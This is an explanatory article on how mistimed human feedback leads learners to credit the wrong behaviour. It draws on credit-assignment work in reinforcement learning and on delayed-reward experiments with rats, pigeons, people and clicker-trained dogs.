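# Mistimed human rewards and the wrong behaviours that agents learn from them

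## How a reward gets credited to a behaviour

A mistimed reward comes too late, too early or after an unpredictable delay, so the learner may connect it with a behaviour other than the one the giver meant to reward. Animal trainers have long known that a treat given a few seconds late can teach a dog the wrong trick. Computer scientists met the same problem when they began to let people train robots and game-playing programs by watching them and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". In both settings the learner has done many things in the last few seconds, and what it learns depends on which of them the reward is credited to.

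### Rewards, trainers and credit

In psychology, a reward is an event that makes the behaviour credited with it more likely. Research on how consequences shape voluntary behaviour, known as the operant literature, calls such an event a reinforcer. As Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, "reward" in artificial intelligence also covers negative values, so a scolding counts as a negative reward.

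An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that studies learning from rewards, the agent looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward. The rewards usually come from a rule that a programmer has written, but here they come from a person, the trainer, who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval live by keyboard, mouse or voice. Knox and Stone call these signals human reward. The agent receives each one as a number with a time stamp, which records when the signal arrived but not which action the trainer meant.

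Temporal credit assignment is the task of deciding which earlier behaviour a reward should strengthen or weaken. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed that a single success follows a vast number of decisions. A chess program that wins after forty moves has to work out which moves led to the win, and whether it won through its own play or luck.

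An attentive trainer makes it much easier to credit a reward to the right behaviour. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, a method for training agents by human reward, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argue that a person can weigh the long-term effects of an action and respond to it almost at once. The learner then has to search only the last moments before the signal, instead of its whole history. Most mistakes caused by mistimed rewards happen within that short window.

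### Contingency and contiguity

An owner tells a dog to sit. The dog sits, but it stands up again while the owner is fumbling in a pocket for the treat. According to the Humane Society's *positive reinforcement training*, a page of advice for pet owners, the dog will think the treat was for standing. This claim comes from trainers' experience, not an experiment, but the example separates two relations that usually occur together. The first is contingency, which means that the reward depends on the behaviour. The owner would not have given the treat if the dog hadn't sat. The second is contiguity, or closeness in time. The treat came straight after the dog stood up, though standing up did nothing to earn it.

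Psychologists put a number on contingency by comparing two probabilities. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* gives the usual formula:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP ranges from +1, when the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, to −1, when the action always prevents an outcome that would otherwise occur. If a dog gets a treat after eight in ten sits, and on one in ten occasions when it does not sit, ΔP is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If treats are equally likely whether or not the dog sits, ΔP is zero, even if some treats come right after a sit.

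The formula alone can still credit the wrong behaviour. If the dog stands up after every sit, treats are also more likely after standing up than at other times, so a simple tally of events gives standing a high ΔP too. Only varied experience can separate sitting from standing, such as when the dog gets a treat while still sitting, or gets up from its bed and receives nothing.

A reward that depends on a behaviour can sustain it even when the reward comes long afterwards. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes rats that had to lick before they received food. They drank at high rates despite long delays between licking and food. They also licked more than control rats, which the paper attributes to the licking requirement.

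Contiguity also has a separate effect, even on people who know how long a reward takes to arrive. In *Reward-Guided Learning with and without Causal Attribution*, Jocham, Brodersen and colleagues (2016) showed volunteers a stream of shapes that crossed a screen one at a time, each for 1.5 seconds. Pressing a button chose the shape on the screen, at a small cost, and a winning choice paid out three seconds later. The volunteers knew about this delay and had practised with it at length. Other payouts, shown in a different colour, came at random, and the volunteers had been told to ignore them.

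A payout correctly made the 30 volunteers much more likely to choose a shape again if they had picked it about three seconds earlier. But it also made them more likely to repeat choices from the last second and a half, which could not have earned it. It had no such effect on choices made about four seconds earlier. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had described this kind of misplaced credit in 1933. In the experiment, it was much weaker than the correct link, but the volunteers were adults with full instructions. A learner that does not know the delay has far less information to counter the tendency to credit its latest action.

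### An agent that acts ten times a second

Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second. One of them is good, and the trainer presses the "good" button 0.6 seconds after it ends. By then the agent has taken six more actions. If the learner credits every press to the latest action, the sixth of these gets the reward and the good action gets none.

Many learning algorithms soften this with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that sets how much credit each one gets from the next reward. An action enters the record with a strength of 1, which is multiplied by a fixed fraction at every later step. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026), a hypothesis paper about behavioural therapy for autistic people, gives the standard form, in which an action's strength after k steps is (γλ)^k. Here γ is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, λ is the persistence of the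 trace, and both lie between 0 and 1. If γλ = 0.9, the good action, six steps back, has a strength of about 0.53, while the strengths of the six later actions add up to 4.69, including 1 for the latest.

What the agent learns depends on what the six later actions were. Suppose the agent has four possible actions and, after the good one, picks among them at random. Over many presses, each of the four receives on average a quarter of the 4.69 credited to the later actions, or about 1.17 per press. The good action also receives its own 0.53, for a total of 1.70. (These sums leave out actions before the good one, which also receive some credit.) The good action therefore receives the most credit and the agent will learn it, but slowly, because most of the credit from any single press goes to actions picked at random.

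Suppose the good action was a left turn, and the agent always drives straight for six steps after turning. Driving straight then receives 4.69 in credit per press, nearly nine times the 0.53 that the turn receives. More presses do not help, because each one repeats the same error. The error does little harm if driving straight was right at that point, but if the agent should have kept turning, the trainer is rewarding it for leaving the road.

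Agents can take ten or more actions a second. Knox and Stone judged in 2009 that a trainer can label single actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several a second. Their simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, so a delay of 0.6 seconds covers four of its actions. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They put the usual human delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, or roughly six to 24 of the robot's decisions. A programmer can slow down a simulation until the trainer can keep up, although this may change the nature of the task, but can't slow down a physical system such as a helicopter in flight.

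### Slow learning and wrong learning

The agent that acts at random after the good action learns the right behaviour too slowly, while the agent that always drives straight instead learns a wrong, or spurious, behaviour from feedback that the trainer intended for something else. Slow learning takes time and patience, but more feedback fixes it, whereas more feedback can make wrong learning worse. A report that mistimed feedback "hurts" an agent should therefore specify which problem it means, since a falling score doesn't show which one occurred.

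*DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that late human feedback can harm the performance of existing learning algorithms if they treat it as immediate. This is a stronger result than a finding that late feedback only slows learning. But it concerns performance, and to show that an agent learned a spurious behaviour, one would have to look at what the agent did and match it to the misplaced credit.

An agent that seems to be learning the wrong behaviour may mostly be learning slowly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study robots that learn by copying a human supervisor, who takes over the controls when something goes wrong. A takeover is a demonstration and carries no reward, but it raises the same question of timing. In their example, a robot veers off its path and the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree. The robot correctly learns to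 avoid trees, but it may not learn to avoid veering, in which case the supervisor has to keep stepping in until a takeover comes early enough to show it how.

Formal accounts can also leave out one of the harms. Cesarano derives an expected change in the learner's preference for the intended behaviour that is proportional to (γλ)^k × ΔP, along with terms for the reward's value and the learner's rate of updating. Because the factors multiply, either a long delay or a weak contingency can bring learning close to a halt on its own. The equation describes slow learning well, but it follows only the intended behaviour and doesn't show which other behaviours received the rest of the credit.

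### Four ways to mistime feedback

Late feedback, the familiar case, can teach the agent to repeat whatever it was doing when the signal arrived. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines delay as the time a person needs to evaluate what the agent did and respond. Reaction time sets the minimum delay, and other causes add to it. Zhu and colleagues mention distraction, small errors that become visible only once they have added up, and growing trust, which leads a supervisor to wait and see whether the robot recovers.

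A trainer may also give a reward too early, for example to encourage a robot arm that is moving towards the right cup but hasn't grasped it yet. This can teach the arm to reach for the cup and stop without grasping it. The usual correction for late rewards makes this worse, because an algorithm that assumes every reward refers to something half a second earlier will credit whatever the arm did before it started to reach.

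No single correction works when the delay between an action and its reward varies. *DQN-TAMER* assumes that the lag depends on the trainer's concentration and the complexity of the situation. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) provides direct evidence of such variation. It measured when people stepped in to help a robot, relative to a fixed point at which the robot began to fail. The timing differed between scenarios, and novices differed from both intermediate and experienced operators. An agent that allows for one fixed lag will sometimes credit the right action and sometimes the ones just before or after it, so it can learn a mixture of the intended behaviour and whatever usually surrounds it.

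In a second experiment by Jocham and colleagues, volunteers assigned credit according to what they believed about the delay. Payouts always came after a random number of trials, but the instructions changed from block to block. Volunteers credited whichever choice the instructions tied to the payout, whether that was the current one or the one made one or two trials back. They spread the credit over several recent choices only when told that the delay was random. Like the misinformed volunteers, an algorithm set to the wrong fixed delay will consistently credit the wrong choice.

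Feedback can also come before the consequences are known. Suppose a trainer praises a warehouse robot for stacking a box quickly, and a minute later the stack falls over. The praise was prompt and was credited to the intended action, but the trainer had misjudged that action. The agent may therefore learn behaviour that looks good at the moment of judgment, and correcting for reaction time will not fix this. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes human foresight as an advantage because a person can predict a delayed outcome and respond to the action at once, but this helps only when the prediction is right. A trainer who waits for the outcome instead gives late feedback, and an agent that takes ten actions a second will take 600 during a minute's wait. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results as an open problem for their method in 2009.

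### What different kinds of evidence can show

Animal experiments give the cleanest evidence that timing alone can change what a learner does, because the experimenter controls both the delay before a reward and whether the reward depends on the behaviour. In the most famous case, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals whatever they did. Because a pigeon's instincts and memory are quite unlike a robot's, its behaviour can suggest what to look for in an agent but does not reliably predict how much of it to expect.

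Observing trainers shows how long people take to respond and what they mean by a press, but not what an agent would learn from the signal. Analysing an algorithm provides part of that answer, because we can calculate exactly which actions it will credit, as in the example of the turning agent. The accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the assumed delay and the assumed behaviour of the agent are.

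In training experiments, a researcher varies the delay, or corrects for it, and compares the resulting policies. Many of these experiments use simulated trainers because they cost less than real people. This is often a weakness, since the simulated delays follow whatever pattern the programmer chose. Zhu and colleagues also used human experts, and found that some gave late feedback without being told to, either because they did not react in time or because they waited to see whether the agent would recover.

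Records from deployed systems show what agents learn from ordinary users. They are the best evidence that a harm occurs in practice, but the least useful for finding its cause. Logs seldom record which behaviour a user was reacting to, and an agent may have learned a bad habit from users who rewarded exactly what they wanted.

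## Animal experiments in which the reward comes late

Psychologists usually study late rewards with a hungry rat, a lever and a machine that drops food into a tray. The machine controls the time between press and food exactly, so human reaction time doesn't affect it. But during the wait the rat sniffs, turns round, visits the tray and often presses the lever again, and these extra presses change the delay it experiences.

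### Three ways to run the clock

With a non-resetting delay, extra presses during the wait have no effect. Suppose a rat's press starts a 30-second wait for food, and the rat presses again at second 28. The food still drops at second 30, so the obtained delay, measured from the latest press, is only two seconds, although the programmed delay is 30. With a resetting delay, every press during the wait restarts the clock. The press at second 28 would then put the food off until second 58, and food never arrives less than 30 seconds after a press.

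Wilkenfield (1991), in *A Comparison of Three Procedures for the Establishment of a Novel Response*, added a stacked delay, in which every press earns its own food after the set time. With a 30-second delay, presses at seconds 0 and 28 bring food at seconds 30 and 58, so the first food again comes two seconds after a press that did not earn it.

A resetting delay guarantees the length of the wait, but it also changes the task. The rat has to press and then stop pressing, and if it presses every 20 seconds it will never eat. A stacked delay is closer to what a human trainer does. A trainer who is about to reward a good turn does not restart the wait when the agent takes another action, and may already be judging that action.

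### Hidden signals and earlier training

Early experiments on delayed reward gave contradictory results. The psychologist John Watson found that animals learned to dig through sawdust for food equally well with and without a delay. But Perin's *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, a later paper from Yale, noted striking differences in how much animals learned at different delays. The gradient in the title is the curve relating the strength of learning to the length of the wait.

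In 1948 the psychologist G. Robert Grice measured this curve with rats that had to choose between black and white alleys. Learning slowed steeply when the food came even a few seconds late. According to Williams (1996), in *Response acquisition with delayed reinforcement in the presence of an irrelevant operandum*, Grice and his contemporary Kenneth Spence concluded that animals learn from late food only because something else rewards them at once, such as a sight or sound they associate with food. If so, an experiment in which late food seemed to work might contain an unnoticed signal. Williams finds flaws in several studies from the 1950s that supposedly had no signal. In each, either a brief change in the surroundings immediately followed the response and reliably predicted food, or the procedure prompted or rewarded the response in some other way.

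Earlier training can mislead in a similar way. Many experimenters first used immediate food to teach an animal to press and only then introduced a delay. Pressing usually became less frequent but did not stop. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, show that late rewards can maintain a habit they would have been poor at building, so continued pressing is weak evidence of new learning. Rats that had learned with immediate food kept pressing after the experimenters introduced a 20-second delay, whereas rats that had the delay from the start pressed little throughout.

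### Learning something new from late food

In 1990 the psychologists Lattal and Gleeson removed both complications. According to Williams, they taught rats and pigeons to eat from the feeder but did not train the response itself. The animals had to discover that a response brought food after a resetting delay, which ranged from 5 to 30 seconds across experiments. Both species learned to respond, even though no light or tone marked the delay.

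Lattal and Gleeson also tested whether the animals would have responded anyway. Animals that had the lever but received no food rarely pressed it. Others received food at the same rate as the learners regardless of what they did, and these animals did not keep responding. Rats still learned when the lever was away from the food tray, so they were not bumping into it on the way to eat.

The click of the lever's switch at each press could still have served as a signal, so in 1993 Critchfield and Lattal replaced the lever with a silent beam of light near the back wall of the chamber. Rats learned to break the beam for delayed food even without an immediate signal. They learned faster when a tone followed the response, so Grice and Spence were right that an immediate signal helps.

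*Acquisition of Lever-Press Responding in Rats with Delayed Reinforcement* (Wilkenfield, Nickel and colleagues, 1992) then compared the three kinds of delay at 4, 8 and 16 seconds, with an extra group on a resetting delay of 32 seconds. Every group that received food learned to press, but the rats generally pressed less often with the resetting delay. According to Williams, only the 16- and 32-second resetting groups learned significantly more slowly than rats fed immediately.

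Wilkenfield reports that rats reached their final rate of pressing sooner with shorter delays when the delays were stacked or resetting, but later with shorter delays when they were non-resetting. Even this comparison therefore does not give one simple delay gradient. The reason for the reversal is not obvious. Short obtained delays do not explain it, because extra presses can also fall close to food under a stacked delay.

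### A lever that does nothing

An experimenter who gives a rat only one lever can see that it is learning slowly, but has little chance of seeing it learn the wrong behaviour. Wilkenfield and colleagues gave their rats a second lever that never produced food. Williams reports that under the resetting delay, the rats often pressed this second lever at least as much as the one that produced food.

This looks like a clear case of misplaced credit. The rat presses the working lever, moves to the inactive one and is pressing it when the food arrives. The procedure allowed this because only presses on the working lever restarted the delay.

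But the same rule also reduced presses on the working lever. Pressing it again during a wait delayed the food, while pressing the dead lever did not. Even a rat that knew which lever produced food would do best to press it once and then leave it alone. A higher count on the dead lever therefore does not prove that the rat attributed the food to it.

Pressing the dead lever may even have helped. Wilkenfield and colleagues suggested that it kept the rats busy, which stopped them from restarting the clock. Schwartz and D. R. Williams had seen something similar in 1971 with pigeons that had to wait six seconds before pecking a key. With that key alone, the birds pecked too soon so often that they earned only 4% of the available food. When the experimenters lit a second key that did nothing, the birds pecked it during the wait and eventually earned 70%. Other researchers saw tail-biting during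 the same kind of pause.

Food may also make an animal more active in general, which would increase presses on both levers. Presses on a dead lever therefore have several possible explanations, and only some involve misplaced credit.

In *Response Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement* (Sutphin, 1998), groups of eight rats could press a lever to earn water after resetting delays of 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds. A second lever did nothing for some groups, but for others, pressing it during a delay cancelled the coming water.

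At eight seconds the rats strongly favoured the working lever in both versions, and behaved much like rats that received water immediately. At 16 and 32 seconds they clearly favoured it only if the other lever cancelled the water. So the rats could tell the levers apart at these delays when a mistake lost them the water, which weakens the idea that the wait had kept them from learning which lever worked.

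However, cancellation meant both that an animal lost its water by pressing the wrong lever and that water never arrived just after such a press. Sutphin's comparison cannot separate the effect of losing the water from the effect of removing these accidental rewards. Either way, a learner may keep up a useless behaviour for a long time if nothing discourages it.

With a 64-second delay, the rats did not consistently tell the levers apart in either version. Most of them still pressed the working lever more than rats that never received water pressed either lever. They may have learned that pressing levers was worthwhile without learning which lever to press, or the water may simply have made them more active.

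### Moving the reward to the other lever

A rat that always presses the left lever appears to understand the task as long as that lever delivers the reward. Contingency-tracking experiments test for this by moving the reward to the other lever and recording whether the animal switches.

Williams ran three such experiments, all with resetting delays. Most of them also postponed the food if the animal pressed the dead lever shortly before the food was due, so it could not arrive right after a wrong press.

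In the first experiment, the reward came 30 seconds after a press, and only the bar a rat pressed first in a session was rewarded in that session. Three of the four rats came to press the rewarded bar more. This proves little, because a rat that starts on its favourite side and stays there would get the same result. Williams then reversed the rule, so that the first bar pressed was the unrewarded one. The rats still mainly pressed the bar they had started with.

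The rats did better when the delay was shorter. At ten seconds, they pressed the working bar more than the other in a larger share of sessions, and at five seconds every rat did so in most sessions. When Williams restored the 30-second delay, they did worse again. This reversal in the same animals is fairly good evidence that the length of the delay mattered. But the task was strange, because each day the rat's first press decided which bar would be useless.

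In the second experiment, the working bar stayed on one side for 55 sessions, moved to the other side for 21, then moved back for 21. The delay was 30 seconds throughout. The three rats mostly favoured the working bar, though they were slow to switch after each move. One still preferred the wrong bar during most of the last stage, and another ended the middle stage pressing both about equally.

For the first 45 sessions, two of these rats could press the dead bar without penalty, much as in the experiment by Wilkenfield and colleagues, but by the end of that stage they rarely did. When Williams began to delay food after late presses on the dead bar, the rats did not make fewer of these presses, and one made slightly more. If accidental rewards had been sustaining the presses, the delay should have made them rarer.

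Williams suggests that the rats of Wilkenfield and colleagues may have pressed the dead lever so much because they were less hungry than hers. Her rats weighed about 70% of their normal free-feeding weight and the earlier ones 80%, and hungrier animals may pay closer attention to what brings food. The difference in schedules may be another reason. In her experiment, an average of 30 seconds had to pass before a press could start the next delay, and until then the rats could press the working lever without postponing anything. In the earlier experiment, every press on the working lever started or restarted the delay.

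The third experiment gave the fairest comparison between the two responses. Four pigeons that already knew how to peck for grain were given two identical yellow keys. Pecking the working key led to grain after a ten-second delay. A peck on either key during the delay restarted it, so no peck could come less than ten seconds before the grain. The working key changed sides irregularly, usually after one to three sessions.

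On the first day after a change, the birds gave at least about half of their pecks to the wrong key, the one that had produced rewards the day before. They gradually shifted towards the right key during that session, clearly favoured it by the second day, and favoured it even more by the third. The change also slowed them down. The four birds' average times to earn 90 rewards ranged from 126 to 192 minutes on the first day and from 93 to 118 minutes on the second.

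These pecks were wrong because the birds were slow to learn that the rewarded key had changed, not because they had misplaced credit. They had correctly learned which key was rewarded the day before. An agent can make the same mistake if its trainer changes the goal. An observer who sees only the wrong behaviour might blame the timing of the current rewards, although the agent learned the behaviour from earlier rewards that were credited correctly.

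Nighbor, Ozga-Hess and colleagues (2019), in *Contingency tracking during unsignaled delayed reinforcement*, used a similar design with pigeons and delays of 2, 5 and 10 seconds. The longer the delay, the smaller the share of pecks on the working key. The share rose again over three sessions in which the key stayed in the same place. They conclude that the relation between response and reward was the main influence on the birds' choices, and this later rise supports that conclusion. The effect of delay is harder to interpret, because pecks on the working key could delay the food, while pecks on the wrong key again carried no penalty. This difference has more time to affect the birds' choices when the delay is longer.

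### Slower learning without much wrong learning

In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, Cardinal and Cheung (2005) used two levers. Every press on one lever earned a food pellet, either at once or after 10 or 20 seconds, and pressing again did not postpone the food. The other lever did nothing, but delayed food could easily arrive just after a press on it.

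Rats with undamaged brains learned more slowly when the food came late, and their final rate of pressing was lower. Still, every group came to press the working lever more than the inactive one. The delay raised presses on the inactive lever only slightly and irregularly. The group with a 10-second delay pressed it more than the group without a delay, but the group with a 20-second delay did not differ reliably from either.

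This is strong evidence that late rewards can slow learning a great deal while producing little wrong learning. It does not show that the rats linked a press to a pellet 20 seconds later every time. Cardinal and Cheung measured the time from the latest press on the working lever to each pellet, and it was often shorter than the programmed delay. The rats therefore received some of their food soon after pressing the working lever, even though an earlier press had earned it. Frequent repetition can help a learner because a late reward for one good action may come soon after another.

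The study also tested rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that responds to expected rewards. These rats learned as well as the others when food came at once. With a delay of 10 or 20 seconds, they pressed the working lever much less than undamaged rats did, but they did not press the dead lever any more often. The damage impaired learning from delayed food without making the rats learn more wrong responses, at least judging by the only one the experimenters counted.

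Slow learning can also lengthen the delay. In the 20-second condition, the damaged rats waited longer than the others between their latest press and the food, partly because they pressed less often. This longer wait made the task even harder for them. In a companion study, *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, delays again slowed learning in undamaged rats, but did less harm to learning in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Every group in that study told the levers apart.

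### People and the rules they make up

A lever press is so simple that a rat may make it repeatedly by chance. Okouchi (2009), in *Response Acquisition by Humans with Delayed Reinforcement*, gave undergraduates a harder task. They saw eight white circles on a touch screen and could earn points by touching the upper-left circle and then the bottom-left one. The points came after a resetting delay of 0, 10 or 30 seconds, and nothing on the screen signalled the delay.

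Eight circles allow 64 ordered pairs of touches, counting repeats, so the students had 63 wrong pairs available, whereas a rat has only one wrong lever. People can learn a new response from delayed points, according to the study. This extends the finding beyond hungry animals and single presses, though people need points much less than hungry animals need food.

People may also solve such a problem differently, by forming a rule, such as "touch the left side and wait", and testing it deliberately. A good rule could easily bridge 30 seconds, since a student has to remember only the rule and not every touch. The volunteers in the experiments by Jocham and colleagues likewise relied on what they had been told about the delay.

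But a rule can also lead a student to keep repeating a mistake. Suppose a student touches all the circles on the left from top to bottom and then waits. If the two circles that count are consecutive in this sequence, any further touches only delay the points, but the student may go on making them indefinitely because the whole routine would seem to produce the points. An agent without language does not make up rules of this kind, so the students' success is weak evidence of how well a simple learning algorithm would cope with the same delay.

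### From levers to faster agents

The waits in these experiments ran from two seconds to more than a minute, while a person training an agent usually responds in under a second. Even this shorter delay can be harmful, because a fast agent takes several actions in that time, whereas a rat may press a lever only a few times in a much longer period.

A rat that sniffs after one press and grooms after the next also spreads any misplaced credit over many behaviours. Animals in the lever experiments are rarely like the agent that always drives straight after turning, except perhaps when a resetting delay gives them a reason to fill each wait with the same activity.

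They may also miss wrong behaviour. A second lever detects only presses on that lever, but a rat could just as well credit its food to a turn or a sniff. Critchfield and Lattal recorded almost no responses at the second place they monitored, but they noticed the rats making movements similar to the rewarded one elsewhere in the chamber. The equipment did not count these movements, so nobody knows how common they were or whether the late food had strengthened them.

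## Experiments with signals that bridge the delay

A dog trainer who can't deliver a treat in time can press a clicker, a small device that makes a sharp double click, and bring the food afterwards. Trainers call this sound a bridging signal. Skinner recommended the method to the public in 1951. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) reports that he demonstrated it in 1952 with a camera flash instead of a click, and took 20 minutes to teach a magazine reporter's Dalmatian to jump up a wall.

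Grice had already shown that a signal can greatly help rats learn from delayed food. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) gives his figures for rats learning to choose between black and white. They needed a median of 20 trials when food came at once and 580 when it came five seconds late. When the right choice was immediately followed by a signal that predicted the food, the median with the same delay was 155, still almost eight times as many trials as with immediate food.

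An immediate tone also helped Critchfield and Lattal's rats, which broke a light beam to earn food 30 seconds later. Neither experiment shows why the signal helped.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The oldest explanation is that the click itself becomes a reward, which psychologists call a conditioned reward or conditioned reinforcer, because food has so often followed it. The animal then gets an immediate reward for the right behaviour, so the delay before the food matters less. If this is correct, the click should work only after the trainer has paired it with food. For a while, the click alone should even be enough to teach a new behaviour. It should also strengthen whatever behaviour it follows, including a mistake.

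The signal may instead connect the behaviour to the food by filling the time between them. Grindle (2005), in *Human learning when reinforcement is delayed*, illustrates the difference with a teacher who says "good" to a child and hands over a sweet some time later. If "good" is a conditioned reward, the child comes to enjoy hearing the word, but if it only fills the gap, the child cares about it only because a sweet is on the way. If signals work by filling the gap, a tone that lasts for the whole wait should work better than a short one at the start.

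According to the marking explanation, a striking event (the marker) makes the animal search its memory for whatever caused it. The animal therefore gives extra attention to its behaviour just before the marker and recalls that behaviour more easily when the food arrives. This means a marker needs no earlier pairing with food. It should help even if it follows both right and wrong choices, because only the right ones lead to food.

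An ordinary click could work in all of these ways at once, so to separate them, experimenters have had to use signals that a trainer never would, such as a tone that follows mistakes as well as correct responses.

### Marking a choice in memory

The psychologists Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas discovered marking by accident in 1979. They trained rats to choose between the black and white arms of a T-shaped maze, and gave them food a minute after each correct choice. One group spent the minute in their home cages, and the other spent it in the maze. They did not expect the second group to learn, but both groups learned quickly. The experimenter had picked up every rat immediately after its choice, and they suspected that this had made the choice memorable.

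One experiment tested whether a signal after each choice could help rats learn when the reward came two minutes later. After every choice, right or wrong, some rats were handled, while others saw a light or heard a burst of noise for two seconds. All three groups learned, but rats that received no signal did not. Edgar (1984) writes in *Marking in a visual operant discrimination in pigeons* that the light and the noise worked better than handling. This makes it less likely that the experimenters had taught the rats by handling them more gently after right choices, although a person still pressed the button that started the light or noise.

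A conditioned reward cannot easily explain these results, since it would have strengthened wrong choices as much as right ones. The signal also had to come soon after the choice. Grindle reports that in another of the 1979 experiments, rats that received the signal 30 seconds after their choice showed no significant learning. If the signal had worked just by making the rats more alert, the late signal should have helped at least as much as the prompt one.

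In a 1983 follow-up, a burst of noise just before the choice helped as much as one just after it. A backward search through memory cannot explain the effect of the earlier noise. The researchers proposed that a sudden noise also draws attention to whatever comes next, in this case the black and white arms.

The benefit of marking has been hard to reproduce. Urcuioli and Kasprow used a similar maze in 1988 and found that rats learned less well if someone picked them up after each choice than if they stayed in the arm they had chosen. Edgar ran eight experiments in which pigeons pecked at lit keys, and found no benefit from marking. He then ran three more in which nothing indicated the start of a trial, and found a clear benefit. He suggested that the birds in the earlier experiments had grown used to the signals, or that the key lighting up had already caught their attention.

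Either way, a clicker would make a poor marker in the laboratory sense. Dorey and Cox point out that such a marker should be unexpected and should not predict food, whereas trainers deliberately make the click familiar, pair it with food and use it only after correct behaviour.

### Comparing the explanations in the same rats

The psychologist Ben Williams (not the Williams who moved rewards from one lever to the other) compared all three explanations in *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement* (1991). Four rats had to press the left lever when a light came on and the right lever when they heard a noise, or the other way round. Once a rat had made ten correct choices in a row, Williams reversed the rule and the rat had to learn again. Food came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after a correct choice. Both levers retracted during the wait, so the rats could not press again before the food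 arrived.

Williams varied when a tone sounded and how long it lasted, and counted the trials the rats needed to learn each reversal. A value of 1 in the table means they needed as many trials as without a tone.

| Choices followed by the tone | Length of the tone | Trials needed, relative to no tone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Whole delay | 0.31 |
| Correct only | First 0.5 or 1 second | 0.41 |
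| Correct and wrong | Whole delay | 1.05 |
| Correct and wrong | First 0.5 or 1 second | 0.98 |

The rats needed less than half as many trials to learn when the tone followed only correct choices, but the tone made almost no difference when it followed every choice, as one would expect of a conditioned reward. A tone that filled the whole delay worked only slightly better than a brief one, and with four rats the difference was not statistically reliable. However, before Williams first tested the brief tone, the rats had already heard the tone last until the food arrived, so the brief tone may have kept some of the value it had gained then.

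The case against marking is weaker. By the time Williams tested it, the tone was already a reward, so a tone after a wrong choice would have encouraged the mistake and could have hidden any benefit to memory. Withdrawing the levers may also have marked every choice, even without the tone. Williams raises both possibilities, though he sees no reason why the first should have cancelled the benefit completely.

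The best evidence for gap-filling comes from a 1982 experiment by Robert Rescorla. He showed pigeons two stimuli, each followed by food five seconds later on half of its trials. A further signal filled the five-second gap on the food trials for one stimulus and on the no-food trials for the other. The pigeons responded more to the stimulus whose gap was filled before food. But later experimenters found that pigeons also responded more to the filler itself when it followed that stimulus, which suggests that the filler had become a stronger conditioned reward there. The experiment also concerned the link between a stimulus and food, so it provides little evidence about how an animal connects food with its own behaviour.

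### When the signal is a reward

Skinner tested the strongest prediction of the conditioned-reward explanation in 1938. According to Feng and colleagues, he paired a sound with food 60 times for four rats, then gave them a lever for the first time. Pressing it produced the sound but no food. The rats pressed rapidly at first but had almost stopped within 30 to 50 trials. A sound that has been paired with food can therefore teach a new behaviour by itself, but the effect soon fades if no food follows.

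Recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward and motivation, fit this pattern. Feng and colleagues explain that once an animal has learned that a signal predicts food, dopamine rises at the signal but not again when the food arrives. If the food does not come, dopamine activity falls below its normal level.

A conditioned reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. Dorey and Cox describe a 1980 experiment by Cronin in which pigeons chose between two keys and received food a minute after a correct choice. One colour of light appeared immediately after a correct choice, and another appeared just before the food. After a wrong choice, the colours appeared in the opposite order and there was no food. A bird that chose wrongly therefore immediately saw the colour that usually preceded food, and the birds came to make more wrong choices.

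This is much stronger evidence of wrong learning than the presses on a dead lever. Being more active in general would not explain why the birds favoured the wrong key, and pecking it was of no use in the task. Food followed only correct choices, but it came a minute late, and the immediate signal that followed a mistake outweighed it.

People can benefit from signals too, though they have other ways to remember what they did. Grindle taught children with autism to match items when the reward came five seconds late. In her first experiment, a signal after only the correct choices seemed to work better than one after every choice. In the second, which used better teaching techniques, the two worked equally well, and both better than no signal. With adults, she found a benefit from marking in only one of four experiments, the one that adequately controlled for their use of language. An adult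 who has named a shape can remember the name until the reward comes, and may not need a marker.

### Clickers outside the laboratory

Most controlled studies of clicker training have found that it does not speed up learning. In 2002 McCall and Burgin taught 48 horses to press a lever for grain. Half of them also heard a buzzer before the grain, but after 90 trials over three days they were pressing no more than the others. Dorey and Cox describe a later study in which 60 horses, divided into six groups, learned to touch a traffic cone with their noses. Adding a click to the food did not help them learn faster either.

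Smith and Davis (2008) got the same result when they taught 35 basenjis to touch a cone, but the clicker group kept touching it for longer once the food stopped, typically for about 40 trials against 25 in the other group. Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, point out a problem with this comparison. The clicker dogs still heard a click after each touch, so they may have kept expecting the food that had always followed it.

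Chiandetti and colleagues taught 51 dogs to open a bread box by pushing up its handle with their noses. A third of the dogs heard a click before the food, a third heard the word "Bravo" and the rest received only food. All 51 learned, and the groups did not differ reliably in the time or number of attempts they needed, or in how well they later opened two unfamiliar boxes.

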